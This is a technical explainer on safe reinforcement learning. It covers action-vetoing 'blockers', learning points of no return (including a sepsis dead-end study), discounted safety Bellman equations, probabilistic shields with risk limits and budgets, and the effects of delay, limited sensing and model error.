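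Suppose a treatment has a 70 per cent chance of putting the patient in a dead-end and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient at once. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the patient reaches a state from which even the best care loses one patient in four. Then

−Q_D = 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85.

The researchers' rule limits how often a policy π may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

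The right-hand side is the highest achievable probability of a good outcome after the treatment, here 15 per cent. The rule enforces a condition called treatment security. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or immediate death with probability at least λ, the policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. In the example, the probability of a dead-end or immediate death is 0.80, so the condition allows the treatment at most 20 per cent of the time, and the rule's limit of 15 per cent satisfies it. Checking the condition directly would require a list of all the dead-ends and the probability of reaching each one, but the rule needs only Q_D.

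If outcomes are deterministic, −Q_D is always 0 or 1, and the rule becomes an ordinary veto that forbids every action leading out of the viability kernel and allows all the others. If outcomes are random, the rule can forbid a policy from always choosing the safest action. Suppose a doctor has three treatments with minimum risks of 85, 40 and 5 per cent. The rule then limits how often each can be chosen to 15, 60 and 95 per cent, so the doctor must give a worse treatment at least one time in twenty. If all three had a risk of 85 per cent, the limits would add up to only 45 per cent, and no policy could obey the rule. The rule comes from earlier work by Fatemi on exploration, where an agent has to keep trying different actions. A blocker would do better to veto any action whose −Q_D is above a threshold, and the researchers in the hospital study also used thresholds.

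Q_R(s, a) is the maximum probability of recovery. If both functions were exact and every patient either died or recovered, Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D and add no information. The researchers learn the two separately because each will contain errors, and one can help confirm a dead-end that the other indicates.

### The sepsis study

Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on records of patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays, and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps with 44 measurements per step. They defined 25 treatments by combining five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

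One neural network condensed each patient's history into a state, and two others learned Q_D and Q_R. Deaths were rare, so every training batch of 64 examples included two from the last steps of patients who had died. The researchers trained the networks on 75 per cent of the patients, tuned them on 5 per cent, and reported results for the other 2,942, of whom 282 died.

The researchers raised a red flag on a treatment if its estimated minimum risk of death was above 25 per cent, with a matching threshold for Q_R. They flagged a patient's state using the median over the 25 treatments. In theory, a state is a dead-end only if even the best treatment has a 100 per cent risk of death, but they did not trust the estimate for the best treatment because the records may contain few examples of it. A red flag on a state therefore means that about half the treatments have an estimated risk above 25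 per cent. That threshold is far below 100 per cent, although the networks tend to underestimate the risk.

The red flags separated the two groups clearly. Almost no survivors had one, while more and more of the other patients did as death approached:

- 24 hours before death, the method flagged more than 12 per cent of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6 per cent.
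- Up to 48 hours before death, it placed 2.7 per cent of these patients in a dead-end, with a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent.
- Of the patients who died, 32.6 per cent kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 per cent of survivors.

Survivors outnumbered patients who died by more than nine to one, so even a low false positive rate can make many of the flags wrong. If the rates in the first item apply directly to the test patients, the method flagged about 34 patients who died and 16 who lived, so about one flag in three was wrong. For flags that lasted more than eight hours, the same calculation gives about 92 deaths and 13 survivors.

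Fatemi and colleagues summarise the 12 per cent as treatments that reduced the patients' chances of survival. The threshold alone doesn't establish that, because a very sick patient may have a risk above 25 per cent with any treatment. Showing that a treatment made things worse requires comparing it with the alternatives. The researchers did this separately for 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, using the period around each patient's first flag. By the networks' estimates, the treatments doctors gave were clearly less safe than the fifth best of the 25 possible treatments, even for patients who recovered.

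In the same comparison, the estimated values began to fall 4 to 8 hours, or one or two steps, before the first flag, and the researchers propose this fall as an early warning. The 4 to 8 hours should not be read as the time left before the point of no return. The analysis also makes some fall almost certain, because when patients are lined up by the moment an estimate crosses a threshold, the average estimate will usually be heading towards the threshold just before. To measure the warning properly, researchers would have to count how often a similar fall occurs with no flag afterwards.

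The fall also coincided with a sharp increase in both fluids and vasopressors. The researchers suggest that these treatments may have contributed to the decline, but the doctors may equally have increased them because they noticed that the patients were getting worse.

### Why records cannot prove that a death was inevitable

One survivor is enough to prove that a state was recoverable, but deaths alone can't prove that a state was unrecoverable, however many there are, because a treatment that nobody gave might have worked. The sepsis study considered only fluids and vasopressors, so even a perfect estimate would show only that no combination of these two could have saved the patient.

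The records also mix the effect of a treatment with the reason for giving it. Doctors tend to give the highest doses to the sickest patients, so high doses can look dangerous even if they help. Fatemi and colleagues argue that survivors and non-survivors did not inherently differ, because their scores were similar before the first flag. But groups with similar average scores could still differ in ways the 44 measurements don't capture, and the researchers leave the causal question to further work.

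Another difficulty is that the researchers count the last entry in the record of a patient who died as the death. That entry may come hours or days before the patient dies, and may mark the moment when doctors withdrew treatment or the patient asked them to. A doctor who believes a case is hopeless may stop treating it, and the death then appears to confirm the belief. For one flagged patient, the notes mention a possible move to "comfort measures only". The researchers take this as evidence that dead-ends exist, but it shows only that the clinicians thought the patient was in one.

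The study used no data from a second hospital, and no clinicians reviewed the flagged treatments. The researchers say nobody should treat a red flag as a mathematical dead-end or use it to deny care. A trial that showed the flags to some doctors and not to others could test whether acting on them saves lives, and any lives saved would show that some flagged patients had been recoverable.

### Learning how many safe actions remain

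The sepsis method estimates the probability of disaster. Heim and colleagues instead learn how many safe actions each state has, which is the safety measure from the first section. For an action that can take any value in a range, such as a steering angle, they measure the width of the safe part of the range. A state with a measure of zero is unrecoverable.

Their agent learns the measure by trial, without a model:

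1. It chooses an action that is probably safe. If there are several, it takes the one it is least certain about.
2. If the system fails, it records a zero for that state and action.
3. Otherwise, it records its current estimate of the measure at the next state.

Learning the boundary from data repeats the backward procedure by sampling. In the spaceship example, once every action in state 4 has ended in a crash, the measure of state 4 is zero. From then on, an action that leads from state 3 to state 4 also gets a zero.

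The agent has to start with high estimates of how safe its actions are, because if it wrongly estimates a safe action's safety as zero, it will avoid that action and never correct the mistake. But high estimates also encourage it to try actions that fail. Heim and colleagues handle this with two thresholds. When counting the safe actions in a state, the agent includes any that might be safe, but it chooses only from those that are very likely to be safe.

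In a simulation of the continuous spaceship, the agent had nearly found the true boundary after 250 attempts, about 20 of which (8 per cent) failed. For a model of a running leg on a spring, it took 500 attempts, with about 40 falls (also 8 per cent). In both cases the researchers could compute the true boundary and use it to choose their settings, which would not be possible on a real robot. They recommend the method for systems where a failure is undesirable but not critical.

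An agent can also use a graded measure to locate the boundary before reaching it. Suppose a vehicle can safely use 30 degrees of steering at three metres from an edge, 20 degrees at two metres and 10 degrees at one metre. The agent can reasonably infer that no amount of steering is safe at the edge itself. On most sides of the running model's boundary, the agent located the boundary this way with few or no failures. On one side, the measure dropped to zero without warning, and the agent had to fail many times to find the boundary.

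The same idea can shape how an agent behaves without any blocker. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) studies entropy regularisation, a common training technique that adds a bonus for varied choices. If an agent chooses evenly among n actions, its entropy is ln n, which is 1.39 for four actions, 1.10 for three and 0 for one. An agent that has to avoid failure can spread its choices only over safe actions, so it collects a smaller bonus in states where few are left and learns over time to stay in states with many. A setting called the temperature determines how much the bonus counts.

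The researchers added a penalty for failure and trained agents on three simulated tasks. In a grid world with a cliff, agents with a higher temperature kept further from the edge but took longer to reach the goal. In the second task, the agent earned more for leaning a pendulum towards 40 degrees, which is too far for its motor to recover from, and received a penalty of 90 for passing 90 degrees. Agents with a higher temperature kept the pendulum closer to upright. The researchers then disturbed the actions with noise that was absent from training, over 100 episodes per setting, and the high-temperature agents tolerated more of it. The results were the same in the third task, a one-legged hopping robot, but at high temperatures some agents learned to stand still.

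An entropy bonus makes the agent give every action some probability, including fatal ones. The researchers prove that a large enough penalty makes the probabilities of fatal actions as small as the designer likes, and that an agent which always takes its most likely action is then completely safe. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, and the necessary penalty grows with the temperature. Experiments support the claim that entropy protects against noise, but there is no precise theory yet. The technique gives the agent a reason to stay away from the boundary, but it doesn't replace the blocker.

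### The safety Bellman equation

A grid calculation finds V(x), the smallest margin the system will ever have under the best actions, but it needs a model. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) showed how to learn V(x) from experience without one in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*.

Reinforcement learning relies on a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the value of the next one. Leaving out the environment's responses, the equation for V is

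V(x) = min { g(x), max over a of V(next state) },

where g(x) is the present margin. This equation has too many solutions. Consider a parked car that is 5 metres from a wall and can stay there for ever. The equation becomes V = min{5, V}, which is true for 5 but also for 2 or −100. A grid calculation avoids the problem by starting from V = g. A neural network starts from arbitrary values, and if its first guess for the parked car is −100, the equation gives it no reason to change.

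Fisac and colleagues add a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min { g(x), max over a of V(next state) }.

For the parked car, the only solution is now 5. Every update also brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so repeated updates converge to the same answer from any starting point. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which uses the equation for humanoid robots, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. If the episode ends now, the present margin is the final result. Otherwise, future margins count too.

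The discount makes the equation solvable but moves the boundary. Suppose an unrecoverable system has a margin of +1 until it crashes k steps from now and −1 from then on. The equation gives

V = 1 − 2γᵏ,

which is positive if γᵏ is less than one half. A blocker that allows every state with a positive V would then treat a doomed state as safe:

| Discount factor γ | Doomed states look safe if the crash is at least this far away |
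|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps |

The discount factor therefore sets a hidden lookahead, like the one in the penalty method. The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, since the solution approaches the true V as γ approaches 1.

*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different equation that has a unique solution with discounting and preserves the boundary's exact meaning. In the paper's test, the learned function agreed with a reference solution computed without discounting.

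The boundary can be hard to learn even when the equation defines it exactly. If a state's value shrinks with γᵏ, where k is the number of steps until failure, then with γ = 0.99 a state bound to fail in 500 steps has a value of about −0.007. A network with an error of 0.01 could give it the wrong sign.

### Removing states layer by layer from a fixed log

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by learning yes-or-no answers. Their method, MoViL, runs the backward procedure on recorded data. Each round, or layer, trains a network on the recorded steps, counting a step as a success if it caused no violation and led to a state the previous round kept. The round then removes states that rarely lead to success.

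To allow for the difference between recorded and best behaviour, the method keeps a state if the estimated chance that a recorded action succeeds is at least 10 per cent. It would keep the turbine's state at step 7, since 20 of the 100 operators took the action that saved the turbine. If only 5 had, the method would wrongly remove the state. During training, Wang and Zhang give successes far more weight than failures so that the network doesn't overlook rare successes, and afterwards they convert its output back to ordinary probabilities. If a recorded run stayed safe for k steps after some state, they never remove that state before layer k + 1, whatever the network predicts.

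They prove that the final set contains no unrecoverable states if the network never overestimates the chance of success by as much as the threshold. The proof also assumes that each action has only one possible result. If outcomes were random, the agent might survive from some state 10 per cent of the time by luck, whatever it did, and the method would keep that state in the set. It would then treat a nearly hopeless turbine as recoverable, because of the same averaging that caused the opposite error earlier.

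Wang and Zhang first tested the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. They trained it on 200,000 recorded steps and compared the result with a boundary computed from the model and with two other methods, FVI and FISOR. FVI keeps the exact boundary but needs a model, and FISOR learns from the recorded steps with a discounted equation.

| Method | Doomed states accepted | Recoverable states rejected | Training time |
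|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FVI | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

MoViL agrees best with the true boundary overall, but it does worst on the more serious error for a blocker, which is accepting an unrecoverable state. FISOR's caution is surprising because discounting alone makes unrecoverable states look safe. FISOR may be cautious because it has to estimate the value of the best action from the recorded ones, and an underestimate makes recoverable states look unrecoverable.

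They then ran MoViL on 17 robot and driving tasks from a standard collection, with three training runs per task. It stayed within the permitted cost of 10 per episode on every task, with average costs of about 0.4 on the robot tasks and 0.3 on the driving tasks. One of the six rival methods, GSCO, also did so, but with lower average rewards (0.52 against 0.56 on the robot tasks and 0.42 against 0.58 on the driving tasks). Wang and Zhang aimed for no violations, but MoViL's average costs were above zero, so some still happened.

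MoViL's weak point is how it chooses a substitute action. When it vetoes an action, it picks the candidate with the lowest predicted cost from a set of ten, without checking whether that candidate is safe. The cost prediction also assumes that the agent will behave as in the log from then on, which brings back the confusion that the rest of the method avoids. An obvious improvement would be to prefer candidates that pass the safety check.

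### Does finding the boundary mean crossing it?

Every method in this section so far has learned from failures, either recorded ones or its own. This is partly self-defeating for catastrophes that must not happen even once. A log with no failures is consistent with every recorded state being far from the boundary, but also with some being a single step away.

The agent can fail in simulation, where failures do no harm, but it then learns the simulator's boundary, which may differ from the real one. Heim and colleagues made the spring in their model of running 20 per cent too soft and used this inaccurate model only to estimate how smoothly the measure changes between nearby states. They located the boundary using trials on the correct model.

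Another approach is to learn from failures that have already happened, as the sepsis study did with 1,881 deaths. This adds no new harm, but it needs records of both failures and rescues from similar states, which don't exist for a new kind of system.

The objection that learning the boundary requires failures is weakest against methods that learn how the system moves instead of where it fails. A driver can test the brakes on an empty road and work out that a car at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop, without hitting anything. The designer specifies which states count as catastrophes, and a model learned from safe driving predicts which other states lead to them. The model may be wrong in conditions where nobody has driven, such as on ice.

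Eisele and colleagues (2026) address this danger with a pessimistic method, Dyna-SAuR. It trains several neural networks to predict the next state and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the model is unreliable. It then trains a blocker entirely inside the model to avoid both failures and unreliable regions. For each state, the blocker divides the possible actions with a line and allows those on one side. If the agent proposes an action on the other side, the blocker substitutes the nearest allowed action. Training rewards the blocker for every step inside the safe and familiar region, and penalizes it for leaving that region or being more restrictive than necessary.

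The agent then acts in the real environment under this blocker, and its experience improves the model. As the familiar region grows, the next blocker can allow more actions. The researchers retrain the blocker from scratch in each round. They start many of the simulated runs from states where earlier runs failed or earned high rewards, since errors matter most there.

The researchers assume that random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so they define recoverable states over a limited time. The discount factor γ sets that time, which averages 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps if γ is 0.99.

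They tested the method on a cart-pole that had to reach a goal at the edge of its permitted range and on a two-legged walking robot whose state has 17 variables, with ten training runs each. They compared it with two other safety methods and one method that had no safety mechanism. On both tasks, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than any of the three. On the cart-pole, none of its runs had more than one failure, and it earned more reward than the other two safety methods. On the walker, it earned about as much as the better of those two. The method with no safety mechanism earned the most. The failure counts exclude any failures in the data each method started with.

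Like the backup-plan check, pessimism works because a blocker needs only a region known to be safe, not the whole boundary. However, the agent can do only what the familiar region allows. On the cart-pole, the starting data were far from the goal, and performance improved gradually as the region grew. On the walker, the region grew less and performance levelled off early. Eisele and colleagues say the method is limited in how well it can expand the region in systems with many variables.

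## Allowing for chance, delay and limited sight

The car, spaceship and gas turbine examples have a sharp boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states because nothing in them happens by chance. When outcomes are random, the boundary blurs. A gust can bring down a drone that was flying safely or save one that seemed lost, so almost every state carries some risk and few are completely hopeless. Real blockers also react late and sense only part of their surroundings. A builder can allow for all of this by making the blocker veto earlier, and can often calculate how much earlier.

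### Choosing a probability and a period

With random outcomes, the designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The usual measure is the least achievable risk V(s), the probability of catastrophe from state s if the agent behaves as well as possible from then on. V is 1 for any state in the catastrophe set. The risk of an action a is the average of V over the states it may lead to:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′) × V(s′),

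where P(s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′.

The designer also has to choose the period over which to count the risk. Suppose a drone has an unavoidable 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting a fatal gust every second. The lowest risk it can achieve is 0.1 per cent over ten seconds, 30 per cent over an hour and almost 100 per cent over a day. With no time limit, every action has a risk of 100 per cent, so the blocker can't use the risk to choose between them.

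For this reason, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, count the risk only over the next 10 steps. They add that errors in a learned model accumulate over longer periods. They tested their blocker on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase, over 300 training games per maze:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won without blocker | Games won with blocker |
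|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The blocker raised the average score in every maze but won few games in the larger ones. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep Pac-Man from being encircled. The blocker misses any trap that takes more than ten steps to close.

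### Absolute and relative limits

An absolute limit allows an action if its risk is at most some fixed λ, such as 1 per cent. Jansen and colleagues use a relative limit, which allows action a in state s if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the risk of the safest action in s,

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take any action that is at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it may take only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it may do anything. Builders should check which meaning of δ a paper uses, because Pranger and Könighofer use the letter for an absolute limit. Raising δ makes their blocker looser but makes the one in Jansen and colleagues stricter.

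The two rules can give opposite answers:

| Safest action | Other action | Absolute limit of 1% | Relative limit, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | allows both | allows only the safest |
| 0.8% | 1.4% | allows only the safest | allows both |
| 30% | 50% | allows neither | allows both |

Jansen and colleagues prefer a relative limit for the reason in the last row. In a bad situation, an absolute limit may leave the agent with no permitted action, whereas a relative limit always allows the safest one. A builder can also keep the absolute limit and add a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer use the least risky action as the fallback, while *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows any action close enough to the safest.

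The first row shows a weakness of relative limits. If the safest action has no risk, twice its risk is still zero, so the blocker vetoes any action with even a tiny risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) found that the relative rule allowed no risky choice in any of its test problems, whatever the value of δ.

### Sliding past the point of no return

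A more serious problem is that a relative limit compares each action only with the alternatives in the present state, and earlier actions may have made all of those worse. Suppose a robot stands on an icy slope above a cliff. Walking down is easy, but the ice is melting, so the robot will eventually have to climb back up and risk slipping over the edge. That risk is 1 per cent from where the robot stands now and doubles with every metre it goes down.

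With δ = 0.5, the blocker allows the first metre down because its 2 per cent risk is only twice the 1 per cent risk of the safest option. From the new position the safest option has a risk of 2 per cent, so the blocker allows the next metre too. The risk keeps doubling and reaches 64 per cent after six steps without a veto. On the seventh step the blocker lets the robot walk off the edge, since half of 100 per cent is less than 64 per cent. Once the least achievable risk reaches 50 per cent, the blocker no longer vetoes anything.

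A stricter δ only slows the rise in risk. With δ = 0.9, each step can raise the risk by 11 per cent of its current value, so the robot's risk can still go from 1 to 64 per cent in 40 steps. Limiting the increase to one percentage point per step has the same flaw, though the rise then takes 63 steps. Jansen and colleagues warned that a sequence of bad choices could still lead to a violation with high probability. Heck and colleagues wrote that such blockers "do not guarantee any safety".

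An absolute limit does stop this slide. With a limit of 5 per cent, the robot can go down two metres, where the risk is 4 per cent, and the blocker vetoes the third. But the limit applies to each action separately, so small risks can still add up, as in the objection from Moldovan and Abbeel. If an action causes a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, a limit of 1 per cent allows it every time. The slide can also restart if every action is already over the limit and the blocker falls back on allowing any that is close to the safest.

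Pranger and Könighofer tested absolute limits in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without sliding into lava. On slippery tiles, it had a 10 per cent chance of slipping sideways in the direction the tile tilted. They trained agents with a limit of 1 per cent, with a limit of 0.1 per cent and with no blocker, and averaged five runs of each. With either limit, the agents soon earned high rewards and had only a few accidents. The agent without a blocker also learned to reach the goal fairly well, but it fell into the lava throughout training. If the model is right, only a limit of zero, which they used in their world with a patrolling adversary, rules out catastrophes. Limits of 1 and 0.1 per cent reduce accidents but don't cap the risk over a whole run.

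### Limiting the total risk

To cap the total, the blocker has to keep account of the risk the agent has already taken. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a budget. The agent starts with a budget equal to the total risk the designer accepts. When it proposes an action, it also assigns a new budget q(s′) to each state the action may lead to. The blocker enforces two conditions:

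- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is at most the present budget.
- Each state's new budget is at least its least achievable risk.

The first condition means that the budget never increases on average. The second means that the budget must be 100 per cent whenever a catastrophe happens, because the least achievable risk is then 100 per cent. If the probability of catastrophe were higher than the initial budget, the average budget would have to rise above its starting value, which the first condition rules out.

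Suppose the agent starts with a risk budget of 5 per cent and repeats the action that has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. After it survives once, its remaining budget q must satisfy 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × q ≤ 0.05, so q is at most 4.04 per cent. After it survives five repetitions, which carry a total risk of 4.9 per cent, the remaining budget is 0.1 per cent. The blocker vetoes the sixth because its 1 per cent risk exceeds that budget. With a budget of 5 per cent on the icy slope, the blocker stops the robot after two metres.

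Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best agent under this blocker does almost as well as the best agent that keeps within the limit. Their method needs a finite model with known probabilities and estimates of V that are never too low, so they use algorithms that give an upper bound on V. The usual algorithm starts at zero and works upwards, so stopping it early gives estimates that are too low, just as stopping the backward procedure early leaves doomed states in the safe set.

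Heck and colleagues ask what a blocker can do with an agent that simply proposes actions, rather than one that learns to manage a risk budget. They prove that no blocker can both cap the total risk and leave every acceptable agent alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a button that causes a catastrophe, and the designer accepts a total risk of 50 per cent. An agent that would press the button in only one of the rooms is within the limit. An agent that would press it in either room always causes a catastrophe. If the agent is in the left room and proposes to press the button, the blocker can't tell whether it would also have done so in the right room. A veto would interfere with the acceptable agent that presses only in the left room. If the blocker allows the press, it must always veto the button in the right room to stay within the limit, and this interferes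 with the acceptable agent that presses only there.

Heck and colleagues therefore let the blocker decide in advance which risks to permit. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of the agent's proposals, permitting each one only if the total risk would stay within the limit even if the agent used every permission as badly as possible. The blocker can also update its list of permitted actions while in use, but only between episodes. If it updated during an episode, it might permit the left-hand button whenever the agent was in the left room and the right-hand button whenever the agent was in the right room.

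They compared several blockers on a task in which the agent manages a battery and tries to serve as many requests as possible before it runs out. The agent here ignored safety, and without a blocker it had a 47.9 per cent risk of reaching a bad state:

| Blocker | Risk, limit 1% | Risk, limit 5% | Risk, limit 20% | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits the increase per action | 47.9% | 47.9% | 47.9% | all |
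| Allows only the safest actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Built from the log | 1.0% | 5.0% | 9.7% | 79–91% |

The rule that limits the increase per action had no effect here, although it reduced the risk in some of the other tests. The blocker built from the log stayed within every limit and allowed more actions than the strictest blocker. It needs a lot of data. In most tests, it took about 40,000 construction steps to come close to its final permissiveness. It also has to remember the agent's past actions, although a version without memory worked about as well in this task.

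### When the veto takes effect late

So far the blocker has known the present state and acted at once. In practice, the sensors, the judgement and the brakes all take time. For the car travelling at 20 metres per second, the last safe veto is 25 metres from the obstacle. If one second passes between the measurement and the braking, the car covers another 20 metres in the meantime, so the veto has to come at 45 metres. With speed v, maximum deceleration b and total delay D, the necessary distance is

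vD + v²/(2b).

A human blocker adds this kind of delay. The overseer in the Pong experiment took about 0.8 seconds per observation, during which this car would travel 16 metres.

The formula assumes that the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the driver can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the car may be going at 23 metres per second when the brakes act, and the necessary distance becomes 55 metres. In general, a state is safe with a delay of D only if every state the system could reach in that time without intervention is still recoverable. For a system that moves in steps, the builder starts with the recoverable states and then, once for each step of delay, removes every state from which any action could lead out of the remaining set. This is the backward procedure with "there is an action" changed to "for every action", because the blocker cannot control the agent's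 actions during the delay. In the gas turbine example, the last chance to cut the fuel is at step 7, so if a veto takes effect one step late, the blocker has to make it by step 6.

A blocker can hold each action back until it has decided whether to allow it, but its information may still be out of date. If the system has no randomness and the blocker knows every action since the last observation, it can calculate the present state and the delay does no harm. Otherwise it has to allow for every state the system could have reached since then. If gusts can push a drone 2 metres in a second, the blocker has to treat a one-second-old position as a circle with a radius of 2 metres. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the game-based blockers of earlier sections to delayed observations and tests them in a grid world and a driving simulator.

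A blocker can safely hold an action back only if the agent can wait. A robot in a corridor usually can, but a car keeps moving while the blocker calculates. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) use the time between decisions to calculate risks. Their agent decides only at junctions, so as soon as it leaves one, the blocker starts calculating the risk of each option at the next. Since other agents are moving too, the blocker must do this for every position they might reach by then. Calculating risks as the agent moves avoids doing so for every state in advance, which took about six hours for the largest Pac-Man maze.

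They tested the method on a two-player version of the game Snake and found that the blocker could do its calculations during play. They can't guarantee that the calculation will finish in time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait. They advise looking ahead more steps than there are between two neighbouring junctions.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tests whether agents trained with a blocker can later do without it. Agents with a blocker always performed better during training. But in most experiments, once the researchers removed the blocker, these agents behaved less safely than agents trained without one. This happened even when the agents received a penalty for each veto, so a builder can't count on penalties to make the blocker unnecessary.

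### When the blocker cannot see everything

A blocker that can't observe the full state can keep a list of every state that fits what it has observed. It then allows an action only if a single plan afterwards would be safe from every state on the list. There may be no such plan even if every state on the list is recoverable, as when the way back lies in one of two directions and the agent doesn't know which. The blocker then has to keep the agent out of that situation until it can find out which direction is right.

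The backward procedure still works, but it has to run on sets of states instead of single ones. The water tank has 602 states, which form about 10¹⁸¹ possible sets. Most never occur, but those that do can still be far too many to compute. The calculation is easy if one state in the set is clearly the worst. If the car's sensors may be wrong by 2 metres in distance and 1 metre per second in speed, the worst case is a car 2 metres closer than it seems and travelling at 21 metres per second, so the blocker has to veto at a reading of 29.6 metres.

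A blocker sometimes can't list every object it must allow for, because a robot's sensors have a limited range and walls and vehicles block their view. *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2011) treats every unseen point as a possible moving object that could go in any direction up to a known maximum speed. The area that is certainly free then shrinks to nothing as the robot looks further ahead in time.

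They therefore settle for the weaker guarantee described earlier, that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. The robot must avoid states from which every braking manoeuvre ends in a collision before it has stopped. They prove that the blocker only has to look as far ahead as the longest braking time, and only has to consider objects appearing at the edge of the visible area, because anything further away must cross that edge first. Checking only some of the possible braking manoeuvres is also safe, but it may lead to needless vetoes.

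For the car, this gives a rule for how fast it may go. While it brakes to a stop in v/b seconds, an unseen vehicle may come towards it at speed w, so the driver needs a clear view of

v²/(2b) + wv/b.

At 20 metres per second, with oncoming traffic at up to 10 metres per second, the car needs a clear view of 50 metres. If a bend limits the view to 30 metres, the car has to slow to about 14 metres per second before it reaches the bend. If braking is delayed by one second at the original speed, both vehicles travel further before the brakes act, and the car needs a view of 80 metres.

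Bouraine and colleagues tested their check in a simulation with a car-like robot, three fixed obstacles and two moving ones. The check considered nine braking manoeuvres, and its main calculations took a few milliseconds. The safety guarantee comes from the proofs rather than the simulation. The proofs assume a maximum speed for moving obstacles, so a faster vehicle could still hit the robot while the robot is moving. The standard also counts any stationary robot as safe, even one that has stopped on a railway line. The researchers mention a stricter alternative, in which the robot must also leave others enough time to stop or avoid it.

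### When the model is wrong

All these probabilities come from a model, and the guarantees hold only as far as the model is accurate. Jansen and colleagues built theirs by counting how often each ghost made each move in small mazes and dividing by the total. A move that never occurred in the data gets a probability of zero, so the blocker treats it as impossible. They recommend collecting data until more would make little difference to the model, but estimating the chance of rare events takes a great deal of data. If a robot has made 100 moves on ice without slipping, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of slipping is below about 3 per cent. To support a limit of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, it would have to make about 3,000 moves without slipping.

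One remedy is to replace each probability with a range and assume the worst value in it. Suppose two slips in a row would send the robot over an edge, and the estimated chance of a slip is 10 per cent. The estimated risk is 1 per cent, which meets a limit of 1 per cent. But if the data are consistent with a chance of a slip anywhere from 5 to 15 per cent, the worst-case risk is 2.25 per cent and the blocker should veto the action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns a model with such ranges. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines worst-case probabilities with a risk budget, so the limit on total risk holds for every model in the range.

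Ranges don't help if the model has the wrong structure. The calculation above assumes that the two slips are independent. If both happen because the robot is on the same patch of ice, the first slip makes the second much more likely, and the true risk may be close to 10 per cent. To account for this, the model has to include the ice in the state.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) use a program that learns a model from the agent's experience during training and regularly rebuilds the blocker from it. The program treats situations as alike if they have led to similar results, so the blocker can veto some dangerous actions that the agent has never tried. In their experiments, the blocker significantly reduced the number of accidents during training. But it can't guarantee safety, because it allows actions it has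 no information about so that the agent can explore. A pessimistic blocker is the better choice if a single accident is unacceptable.

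## Finding out whether the blocker vetoes too late

A builder can unknowingly make a blocker that vetoes too late, for example by choosing too short a lookahead or overlooking a delay in the brakes. The clearest sign is a series of vetoes followed by the catastrophe. In state 4 of the spaceship example, a blocker that vetoes only the crash rejects every proposal, and the ship still crashes. After a timely veto, the agent can normally continue its task.

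Another sign of a late veto is that the blocker has no safe action left to substitute. Many blockers then fall back on the least dangerous action, and a builder should log every time this happens. A blocker with the exact boundary never needs this fallback if nothing happens by chance, so each use means that the state was already unrecoverable or that the blocker misclassified it.

High accuracy on single actions can hide late vetoes. Suppose a system makes 1,000 runs of 100 steps each, and ten of them (1 per cent) end in catastrophe. In each of these ten, the blocker vetoes the last five proposals, any of which would have caused the catastrophe at once, but by then the catastrophe can no longer be avoided. If reviewers call an action dangerous only when it directly causes a catastrophe, all 100,000 of the blocker's decisions count as correct. If they also count the ten actions that crossed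 the point of no return as dangerous, the accuracy is still 99.99 per cent.

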